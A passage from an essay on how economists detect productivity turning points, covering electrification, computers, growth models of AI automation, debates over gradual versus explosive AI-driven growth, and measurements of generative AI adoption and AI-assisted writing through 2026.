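Even with seventy years of hindsight, it would be wrong to credit the whole surge to electricity. Before 1914, more than a million European immigrants arrived in the United States each year. The war interrupted this, and legislation in the early 1920s kept it from resuming. After 1920, the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright treat these labor market changes as a second, largely independent source of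 the surge, though they think the changes and electrification reinforced each other.

Some of the change was visible in factories. In 1934 the economist Harry Jerome, who directed surveys of American manufacturing, reported that rearranging factories had widely cut the cost of moving materials. The change in the national productivity trend took longer to establish. In 1961, some forty years after that change, Solomon Fabricant called it "one of the most interesting facts before us" in his introduction to John Kendrick's long study of American productivity. In 1999 David and Wright wrote that economists and historians still often overlooked it.

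### Computers and the Solow paradox

In July 1987 the American economist Robert Solow wrote in *The New York Times Book Review* that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour had grown by nearly 3% a year until the early 1970s but only about half as fast since then, although computers had spread through offices and factories. This puzzle became known as the Solow paradox.

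In a 1990 paper, David replied that an observer in 1900 was living about as many years after the first electric lamps and power stations as his own readers were after the first microprocessors. Anyone looking for electricity's effects in the productivity figures of 1900 would also have been disappointed, and would have been wrong to conclude that none were coming.

Growth did pick up a few years later. Nordhaus (2002) dates the rebound to 1995, while the economists James Kahn and Robert Rich's method dates it to 1997. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), which Kahn and Rich wrote with a colleague, reports that output per hour grew by an average of 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1996, 2.9% a year over the next ten years, and 1.6% a year from then until 2022.

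David's comparison was therefore right about the delay but much less accurate about what followed. The productivity surge from computers began about 25 years after the first microprocessors, whereas factory electrification had taken nearly 40 years from the first power stations. The surge from electrification helped start a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s, while the one from computers ended within about a decade.

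### How long forecasters took to notice

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the forecasts of long-run growth in output per hour that experts published at the time. The table shows them in per cent a year. Two sets come from government bodies, the Congressional Budget Office and the President's Council of Economic Advisers. The third is the average answer in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which covers mainly private economists.

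| Early in | Budget Office | Council | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The late jump that made the 1990s a cautionary case is clearest in the Council's forecasts, which had risen by only a tenth of a point by early 1999. The Council had also been slow to lower its forecast during the slowdown of the 1970s. The forecast was 2.8% in 1970 and still 2.4% in 1974, after growth had already slowed, and it did not fall to 1.5% until 1979.

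Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces this behaviour well. Each year, the forecaster moves the estimate of trend growth 11.5% of the way towards the latest growth figure. If the true trend rises by 1.5 percentage points and stays there, the estimate will on average have closed 22% of the gap after two years, 46% after five and about 70% after ten.

A forecaster has reason to adjust this slowly, because the lasting shifts in productivity growth in the 1970s and 1990s were only about as large as its usual year-to-year variation. A rule that moved 22% of the way each year would close half the gap within three years, but it would also react more to every recession and recovery.

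How quickly people recognise a change may also affect the economy. In a model by Edge and colleagues, if people immediately recognise a lasting rise in productivity growth, they push up long-term interest rates, and investment and employment fall sharply. If people learn gradually, interest rates rise slowly, and investment and employment boom. The late 1990s looked much more like the second case, so the boom that made the period feel like a new era may have depended partly on people being slow to see that productivity growth had risen.

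Forecasters were also working with figures that later turned out to be wrong. Kishor notes in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* that the first official estimate of productivity growth for 1996 was 0.8%. After years of revisions, including a change to count software as investment, the estimate rose to 2.7%. In February 1997 the published average for the previous ten years was 0.7%, so a forecast of about 1.5% was rather optimistic at the time. Better statistical judgement could not have detected the acceleration, because it was not yet in the published data.

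The same survey's forecast missed the end of the surge. It rose to about 2.5% by 2004, just as growth was slowing, and productivity grew by only 1.3% a year over the next ten years. Forecasters had mostly relied on recent growth rates, so their forecasts lagged behind both the rise and the fall.

### Could a better method have seen it sooner?

In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, Kahn and Rich tried to shorten the delay by looking for a trend common to output, pay and consumption, each measured per hour of work. If workers become lastingly more productive, their pay and spending should eventually rise too. The model assumes that the common trend is always in one of two states, growing by about 2.9% or 1.3% a year, and estimates the probability of each. An earlier version, *Tracking the new economy*, had found that productivity figures alone were not enough evidence of a change.

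To test the model fairly, they ran it on the data as published each August in the 1990s, before later revisions. By 1998 the estimated probability of high growth had clearly risen, and by 1999 the estimates were almost the same as those made with full hindsight. The model thus detected the change within two years of when they say it happened. Most economists accepted the new trend only later, when productivity held up during the 2001 recession. They also tried adding share prices to the model, because investors might notice the change first, but the prices were so volatile that they made the estimates less reliable.

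This is encouraging, but Kahn and Rich designed the model after the 1990s acceleration had become well known, so they already knew what result it should produce. The slowdown of the mid-2000s was a harder test because the model existed before anyone knew about the slowdown.

For about a year from mid-2005, the model indicated a return to low productivity growth. Then statisticians revised pay figures upwards, and in November 2006 the estimated probability of low growth was below 5%. Kahn and Rich called the earlier warning a "false alarm", but it turned out to be right. By August 2007 further revisions had lowered productivity growth for the previous three years, and the model now put the start of a slowdown in 2004.

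The model's estimates wavered again after strong productivity growth in 2009. *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) reports that the probability of low growth was around 40% in June 2011, and that new and revised data raised it to about 90% two months later. The Cleveland Fed article says the model detected both changes within about two years. That is fair for the model's August readings, but the article omits that the model gave a high probability to the wrong growth regime in late 2006. The article also mentions several false signals, mainly around events such as the 2007–2009 recession.

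*Productivity and Potential Output before, during, and after the Great Recession* (2012) shows that productivity had slowed before the financial crisis, so the crisis cannot have started the slowdown. Someone who began to pay attention in 2008 could easily have been wrong about the cause as well, by blaming the crisis.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Recognizing a turning point took centuries for the first economic growth in England, about forty years for electrification, and roughly five for computers. Most of this improvement comes from better records. Britain had no regular statistics of national output in 1800, while economists now get new figures every quarter. Those figures are still noisy and subject to revision, so the delay may not keep shrinking at the same rate for AI.

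Slow productivity growth now is equally compatible with a later AI boom and with none. People often cite electricity in reply to doubts about AI's economic importance, because it shows that a major technology can go decades without much effect on productivity. But economists study electricity and computers because the surge in productivity eventually came, and a technology that never produced one would have looked the same in its early years.

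The causes of delay may differ too. A firm can start using a chatbot on the computers it already owns, whereas unit drive often required a new building. But much of the benefit of electricity came from reorganising the work, and firms may have to do the same with AI. While they reorganise, measured productivity can fall for a time, which economists call the productivity J-curve. Three cases are too few to give a typical waiting time, especially since the starting date is partly a matter of choice. For example, the wait for the computer surge was about fifty years if counted from the first electronic computers of the 1940s.

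For most of the economy, these breaks were also small in any single year. English productivity growth rose from zero to about 0.2% a year, and later to 0.5%. The American acceleration of the 1990s was about 1.5 percentage points, no larger than an ordinary good year. The change in the 1920s was bigger but concentrated in manufacturing. Economists would probably take several years to agree that AI had added a point or so to annual growth. They would hardly need a statistical test if output per hour began to rise by 10% a year, but none of these three cases is a precedent for that.

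## What growth theory says about sudden and gradual change

No new technology has yet made an advanced economy grow by 10% a year, so anyone who expects this from AI has to argue from theory. Growth theory is the part of economics that explains why output rises over the long run. Its models of automation can produce sudden or very gradual change, depending largely on the tasks machines still cannot do.

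### How the remaining tasks hold back output

Most products require many tasks, and doing one very well doesn't make up for leaving another undone. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of development on this idea in 1993, and economists now call such critical parts of a process "weak links".

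In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. They argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". For example, as machines made food cheaper, farming shrank as a share of the economy, so each further improvement in farming added less to total output.

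A small example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that one unit of output takes 100 tasks in fixed proportions, so that extra work on one task cannot replace missing work on another. The economy has 100 workers, one on each task. Machines then take over 50 of the tasks at no cost and can do them as fast as anyone needs. The 50 displaced workers move to the other 50 tasks, which now have two workers each and go twice as fast, so output doubles. In general, if machines do a share s of the tasks,

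output = 1 / (1 − s)

where output before automation was 1. Output is 2 at a share of 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Automating the first 50 tasks adds one unit of output, while automating the ninety-ninth adds 50.

Now let machines take over two more tasks every year. The last column shows how much output grows over the following year.

| Year | Share automated | Output | Growth over next year |
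|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.25 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 40% | 1.7 | 3.4% |
| 30 | 60% | 2.5 | 5.3% |
| 40 | 80% | 5 | 11% |
| 45 | 90% | 10 | 25% |
| 48 | 96% | 25 | 100% |
| 49 | 98% | 50 | no limit |

Automation advances at a constant rate, but output takes 25 years to double and then grows fivefold between years 45 and 49. Growth doesn't reach 10% a year until year 39. Output in year t is 50/(50 − t), a hyperbolic curve like the one Korotayev fitted to the milestone lists. Here the cause is clear, because each newly automated task frees workers for the shrinking number of tasks that still need them.

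### What the late jump depends on

The jump comes from the assumption that the last tasks are as easy to automate as the first. If machines instead take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by 2% a year for ever. Machines do 90% of the tasks after 114 years and 99% after 228, but growth never speeds up. Aghion and colleagues get the same steady growth in a fuller model. This pattern also resembles the American record, in which income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years while electricity, engines and computers took over one kind of work after another.

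Growth can also speed up and then settle. If the automated share of tasks, s, follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, output grows at a rate of r × s, where r is the growth rate in the logistic formula. With r at 10% a year, output grows by 1% a year when machines do a tenth of the tasks, 5% when they do half, and nearly 10% when they do almost all of them. This would be an enormous change with no obvious date for a turning point.

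Some tasks may stay with people permanently. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, suggest that for decades people will probably still run kindergarten classrooms and help patients with dementia through confused nights. If machines can never do 5% of the tasks in the example, output cannot exceed 20 times its starting level. Growth would climb past 30% a year and then stop before year 48.

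The example also assumes that displaced workers move at once and are equally good at their new tasks. If they stay unemployed, output does not rise, because each remaining task still has only one worker. In practice, moving to a new task takes retraining and often a change of employer or city. A sudden advance in AI could therefore raise output only gradually, with unemployment as the first visible sign.

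A shortage of machines can also limit growth. Suppose an economy has machines that can do five times as much work as its labour force. Output then rises only until machines do five-sixths of the tasks, when it is six times what it would be without automation. After that, machines are the scarce input, and further growth requires more of them. AI needs data centres and power stations, and physical work would also need robots, so the time spent building them could slow the last part of the curve even if the software were ready.

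Tasks are also rarely in strictly fixed proportions. Economists describe how easily one task can make up for another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero for fixed proportions. Between zero and one, every task remains essential. At one or above, free and unlimited production of a single task would be enough to make total output infinite, which is one reason economists doubt that σ is so high. Jones and Tonetti calculate what an economy gains when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes:

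output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of total costs spent on those tasks, and Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. If machines became infinitely good at all human cognitive work, which accounts for about a third of the economy, output would rise by about 19%.

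That second figure is smaller than most people would guess, partly because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. In an economy that used only labour, moving them into the remaining tasks would multiply output by another 1.5, for a total gain of about 78%. The value of cognitive automation therefore depends heavily on whether former office workers can find useful physical work.

### Simulations of the coming decades

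Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues from the weak-link model that growth will probably accelerate but that the large gains will come late, after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. His main historical evidence is that American growth stayed near 2% a year even though an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

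Jones and Tonetti turned the argument into simulations with a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In their slow case, machines improve relative to workers as they have across American business since 1950. In the March 2026 draft, growth in this case rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend.

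They ran this case in three versions. In one, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In another, people always keep 3% of the tasks and growth falls to a low rate. In the third, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The growth paths in all three are indistinguishable for about 75 years. If the model is right, economists in the 2080s could still not know whether a turning point was coming, even with excellent data.

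In the fast case, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation begins with growth of 4.2% a year, which is already about twice the long-run American rate.

The historical inputs are less solid than the mathematics. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period. They estimate that in American business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The future pace of automation is also in dispute. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of the reasoning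 but thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to assume, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

### The case for gradual change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the best-known version of the gradual view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the Internet, both of which had large effects. They treat improving AI methods, building useful products, deciding to adopt them, and reorganising work around them as separate steps. The later steps depend on how fast people and institutions can change. In medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous, organisations also need evidence from real use before they can rely on a system, and better models do not speed up the gathering of that evidence much.

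Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest economic effects to take decades, much as factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Their argument adds a delay to the weak-link model, between when machines can do a task and when they take it over. The argument is strong for hospitals and courts, but weaker for programming, where users can often test the result immediately and a new model arrives as a software update. It would also be weaker if AI systems could do much of the work of adapting a business to AI.

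The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put a number on the gradual view in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a standard approximation:

productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

Daron Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect tasks worth about 20% of the economy. He then assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those tasks within ten years, which gives 4.6% of the economy. Experiments with early AI tools suggested savings of about 27% on labour costs, or about 14.4% of total costs, since labour is only part of the cost of a task. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

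The arithmetic is sound, so any disagreement has to be about the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of them and arrived at about 0.7 points a year, ten times the original estimate. Both estimates cover a single decade and rely on evidence of what AI could do in the early 2020s. The formula leaves out new products and the possibility that AI speeds up research. It is a reasonable guide to the effect of cheaper office work, but it cannot rule out a later jump because it omits the feedback that would cause one.

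The larger of the two estimated changes would also be easier to detect. Van Norden's simulations suggest that economists might confirm a lasting change of 0.7 points within five years. A change of 0.07 points would be too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had looked for the effects of the computer and the mobile phone in figures for gross domestic product and could not find them. Both technologies spread so slowly, and improved in so many small steps, that their effects blended into the existing growth rate. He regards AI as a continuation of computing and expects its effects to blend in too.

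Patel replied that AI able to do any job would differ from earlier tools because it would amount to new labour. Places such as Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew very fast when they had many capable workers and plenty left to build, and he said AI could create similar conditions everywhere. He added that growth rates have jumped before, in the Industrial Revolution. Karpathy doubted that a complete replacement for human workers would arrive all at once, and expected systems that do some tasks well and fail at others.

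In terms of the simple model, Karpathy's expectation resembles the version in which machines take over a steady fraction of the remaining work each year, and Patel's resembles the version in which they take over all of it. Past growth figures cannot show which is right, because no technology has yet come close to replacing all human labour. Patel's historical example is also less clear than it sounds, because the acceleration of growth in England took many decades.

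### The case for abrupt change

The argument for explosive growth relies on a feedback loop. For most of history, according to one influential theory, larger populations produced more ideas, ideas raised output, and higher output supported larger populations. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. If computers can do research, AI could restore the loop, because an economy can use extra output to build more computers, which will produce more ideas.

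In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If it grows by 2% a year at size 1, it grows by 4% at size 2 and by 20% at size 10. Its output in year t is 50/(50 − t), the same curve as in the automation table. Disappearing bottlenecks and self-reinforcing research can therefore produce the same slow start and abrupt end, and output figures alone would not show which was at work.

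Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, examined the argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate, which would double output in under three years. He considered it plausible this century if AI could replace human workers across most or all tasks. Garfinkel's doubts about ancient economic data weaken the historical part of the case, but the prediction about AI depends on machines becoming a nearly complete substitute for labour, not on that history.

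In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the debate, including objections such as regulation, physical bottlenecks in production and the time automation would take. They found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly substitute for human labour, but thought nobody could yet justify high confidence in it.

Aghion and colleagues show that when every task is essential, output explodes only if machines do all of them. When tasks can replace one another a little more easily, with σ equal to one, output can become infinite while people still do some of the work. They also consider an AI that improves its own intelligence without limit. If physical tasks are essential, even this AI might have only modest direct effects on output. It would cause an explosion only if it also found ways to greatly speed up physical work.

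People who expect abrupt change also disagree about how much warning there would be. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one because he expected somewhat weaker AI systems to transform the economy before the most powerful ones existed.

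"Slow" is a relative term. Output that doubles in four years grows 19% a year, while world output, growing at 3%, takes about 23 years to double. The curve in the automation table counts as a slow takeoff because its output doubles between years 42 and 46, before the first one-year doubling, from year 48 to year 49. Society would have seven years to notice and respond, from the start of the four-year doubling to the end of the one-year doubling. Many self-described gradualists would regard those seven years as the clearest turning point in history.

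### Whether AI research is already feeding on itself

An explosion might begin inside AI companies, where AI systems already help build their successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether this feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which progress in AI capabilities would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers.

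In some growth models, whether AI progress accelerates depends on three effects multiplied together: how much improvements in AI increase research effort, how much that effort makes algorithms more efficient, and how much those efficiency gains improve AI. If each round of this loop has a bigger effect than the last, progress accelerates. If not, it slows unless companies keep adding people and machines.

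To test the condition, they assumed that algorithms had been improving about as fast as research inputs grew, with both tripling each year. They also estimated how much better algorithms raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With these values, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is roughly 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too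 high, which would put the feedback even further below the threshold.

The result is fragile. It assumes that algorithms triple in efficiency each year, a figure from research published in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues list one newer estimate of tenfold, which alone would lower the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. They expect the effect of each point to increase as models improve, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

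Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a lasting explosion either. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them infinitely efficient. Total efficiency doubles, then stalls until someone improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it is the same weak-link problem within AI development. Shortages of computing power or data, or political resistance, could have the same effect. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

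The acceleration could also remain narrow, with AI improving rapidly at programming and mathematics but more slowly at messier work. AI could then transform a company's research while national output barely changed. For society as a whole, the turning point would come later or not at all.

It might be hard to see when the threshold is crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a related model to show that AI research can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up. Rapid progress can also occur without any self-amplification, for example because a company has unusually productive researchers. Neither a sudden run of impressive models nor steady progress would therefore be good evidence of whether the threshold had been crossed.

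### The economists' statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 a group of economists and AI researchers published "We Must Act Now", a short statement on how AI could change the economy. It says AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years. It adds that this could cause a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" (quoted in Guggenheim, *AI's economic reckoning*). The statement warns of large-scale job losses, notes possible gains in living standards, and calls on economists, governments and technology leaders to prepare.

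The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement. More than 200 people, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed by its release, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the signatories included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Forbes (2026) later reported nearly 1,800 endorsements.

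The list of signatories shows that fear of a rapid transformation is no longer confined to AI companies and their supporters. But the statement is a judgement, not a research finding, and it includes no model or estimate of growth. Its main claims are only about what "may" or "could" happen, so a signatory can accept them and still think a slow transition more likely. Acemoglu supported the statement, but his published comment was about steering AI to benefit workers and did not address how fast change would come.

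Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic, said in the press release that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but might have "only a few years" to adapt to AI. Cunningham said in the same release that it was extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what would happen next. Two months later, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimated in a paper that the feedback in AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Their estimate is consistent with the statement, because it describes the recent past and the statement concerns what could happen within ten years.

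## Changes in use, writing and online behaviour since 2022

People have been using generative AI for almost four years, long enough to leave traces in surveys, published texts, recorded speech and online forums. Some trends in these sources changed direction soon after ChatGPT appeared.

### How quickly people took it up

By December 2024, OpenAI was reporting more than 300 million weekly ChatGPT users worldwide. That count shows little about how much people rely on ChatGPT, so national surveys are more useful. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming ran the first nationally representative US survey of generative AI use at work and at home. They borrowed their main question from a government survey that first asked Americans in 1984 whether they used a computer for their job. This let them compare the use of generative AI with that of the personal computer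 and, less exactly, the Internet.

How quickly generative AI seems to have spread compared with earlier technologies depends on the starting year chosen for each. Bick and colleagues chose 1981 for computers, when the IBM PC was released, 1995 for the Internet, when it opened to commercial traffic, and 2022 for generative AI, when ChatGPT was released. Counting from those years, 25% of workers used a computer after three years and 27% used generative AI after two. But three popular computers, including the Apple II, had gone on sale in 1977. Counting from then, computers took seven years to reach 25%, which makes generative AI look more than three times as fast instead of slightly faster. Bick and colleagues had a reason to choose 1981, since the IBM PC was the first computer to sell over a million units, but they also relied partly on ChatGPT's answers about the dates.

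Americans have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the Internet. Counting from 1995, about 20% of Americans were online after two years and 60% after seven. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). Moving either starting date by a year would not close the gap.

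Cost probably explains a good part of why generative AI spread faster than earlier technologies. Early Internet users needed a computer, a modem and a subscription, while anyone already online could try ChatGPT for free. Outside work, 34% of people used generative AI in 2024, compared with 5% who used computers in 1984, when they had to buy their own machines. At work, the two rates were about the same.

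The headline figures also count any use as adoption, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as much as a programmer who works with one all day. In the 2024 surveys, 39.6% of adults were users, but only 9.2% had used generative AI every day in the previous week, and 7.3% were users who had not used it at all that week. Newer polls show the same gap. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026 and roughly one in four did so daily. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reported that in a Gallup poll from the same month, half of workers used AI in their jobs but only 13% used it daily.

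The table shows the later results from Bick and colleagues' survey, taken from their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

| Quarter | Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% | 1.7 |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0% | 1.6 |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | 3.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 54.5% | 2.7 |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | 1.4 |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% | 1.9 |
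| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 3.9 |

The first two figures are higher than the original 39.6% because Bick and colleagues later revised their estimates. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives 45% for late 2024, a revision about as large as half a year of growth.

Nothing in the table looks like a turning point. The share rises by about ten points a year throughout. Each survey covers around 5,000 people, so sampling error could shift any quarter's gain by two points either way. The steepest rise must have come earlier. Hardly anyone used generative AI before ChatGPT, so adoption rose by about 45 points in the 21 months to August 2024, and by only 17 points in the next 21. If overall adoption follows an S-curve, its inflection point had probably passed before this survey began.

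### A jump that came from a questionnaire

The share of firms reporting AI use in the US Census Bureau's regular survey rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, then to 17.3% in November, according to figures from the research group EIG. On a chart, the jump from September to November looks like a turning point in US firms' adoption of AI.

In November the Bureau changed its question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to AI use "in any business function", which also covers work such as marketing and accounts. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption on the old question had grown by 68% in the year to September. That is about four percentage points, or a third of a point a month. Two more months at that pace would have taken the share from 10% to a little under 11%, so roughly nine-tenths of the jump came from the new wording.

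A statistical test for a structural break would very probably have found one here, because it uses only the numbers, not information about how they were collected. The writer Dror Poleg avoids the problem by plotting the results for the two wordings as separate lines.

The share stayed between 17% and 20% on the new question from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Even if it rose from the bottom of that range to the top, it grew by three percentage points in about five months, compared with more than seven in the two months when the wording changed.

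Firms did not expect a sudden change. Around the end of 2025, they predicted that AI adoption would reach 22% within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that firms' expectations for the first half of 2025 had been about right.

Different surveys also give very different answers for the same date, as the next table shows.

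| Measure, around the end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers whose employer has adopted AI | 78% |

Weighting by employees raises the first figure because large firms use AI more. By spring 2026 the share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. The 78% comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior managers. It includes people who don't use AI themselves but work for a company that does, and TechInformed reports that managers may also overstate adoption because it sounds good. Anyone comparing the 18% from one survey with the 78% from another could easily mistake a difference in definitions for a sudden, large rise in AI use.

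### Scientific papers

Published texts give a record of AI use that doesn't depend on survey answers. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) adapted the method used to estimate excess deaths in a pandemic. They measured how often each word appeared in biomedical abstracts in 2021 and 2022, extended the trend to 2024, and compared the result with actual use. "Delves" was 28 times as common as the trend implied.

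A study of biomedical abstracts found 382 words with unusual increases in the first half of 2024, twice the pandemic peak of 189 in 2021. Nearly all the pandemic words were about the subject, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", while nearly all the 2024 words were matters of style, such as "intricate" and "notably". No medical event would make thousands of researchers adopt these style words at once, so chatbots are by far the most likely cause. The published version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

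That figure is a minimum, and Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, showed that it was far too low. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with a single word. On the old trend, "these" should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. The gap of 17 points leaves out AI-edited abstracts that would have contained the word anyway. Only the other 67% of abstracts could show a change, which gives

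share edited with AI ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 0.17 / 0.67 = 25%

They then used hundreds of such words together, so that almost every AI-edited paper would contain at least one. This let them estimate the share of AI-edited papers rather than only its minimum. For whole papers, the estimate was 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025, reaching 89% in December 2025.

A paper counts even if its authors had a chatbot polish only one paragraph. In passages of equal length, signs of AI appeared in 68% of Discussion sections but only 32% of Methods sections. The estimate also relies on extending the 2018–2022 trend for three more years, during which some authors may have picked up the chatbot style without using a chatbot and others may have learned to avoid it. Still, it is close to the result of a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of researchers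 said they used AI for help with writing.

Biomedical papers show the clearest break in any of the written records, but the change was gradual. Chatbot use in them began to climb in early 2023 and was still climbing at the end of 2025, although it cannot rise much further. It varied widely between countries, from 28% in the United Kingdom to 85% in South Korea, probably in part because many researchers use chatbots to improve their English. Most people never read biomedical papers, and even those who do could hardly notice that the word "these" had become more common.

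### Complaints, press releases and job adverts

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the text in four kinds of writing came from AI between January 2022 and September 2024. By late 2024, the share was about 18% in complaints from customers of financial firms, up to 24% in company press releases, 14% in United Nations press releases, and just under 10% in job adverts from small firms.

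Their method compares the wording of real texts with samples that researchers wrote with AI, so the result depends on which systems and instructions produced the samples. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two earlier teams used this approach on the same computer-science abstracts and got 35% and 18%. The method can also find AI writing where there is none. In a test on complaints from before ChatGPT, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports an estimate of 1.8% for texts that contained no AI writing. An error of that size matters little for a result of 18%, but more for the roughly 3% that the same work found in LinkedIn job adverts from firms of all sizes.

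AI use in all four kinds of text rose rapidly after ChatGPT's release but had levelled off by 2024. Liang and colleagues suggest that most people who wanted to use AI for this kind of writing may already have been doing so, or that newer models may have become harder to detect. The second explanation seems at least partly right, since overall adoption kept rising for the next two years, and the estimated share of biomedical abstracts showing AI use rose from 31% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. But researchers and press officers may behave differently, and the data on press releases stop too early to show which explanation applies to them.

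Readers would have had trouble seeing this break too. Press releases were formulaic long before 2022, and people who read complaints to a regulator mostly don't know the writers. Staff who read hundreds of these documents were probably best placed to notice.

### Spoken language

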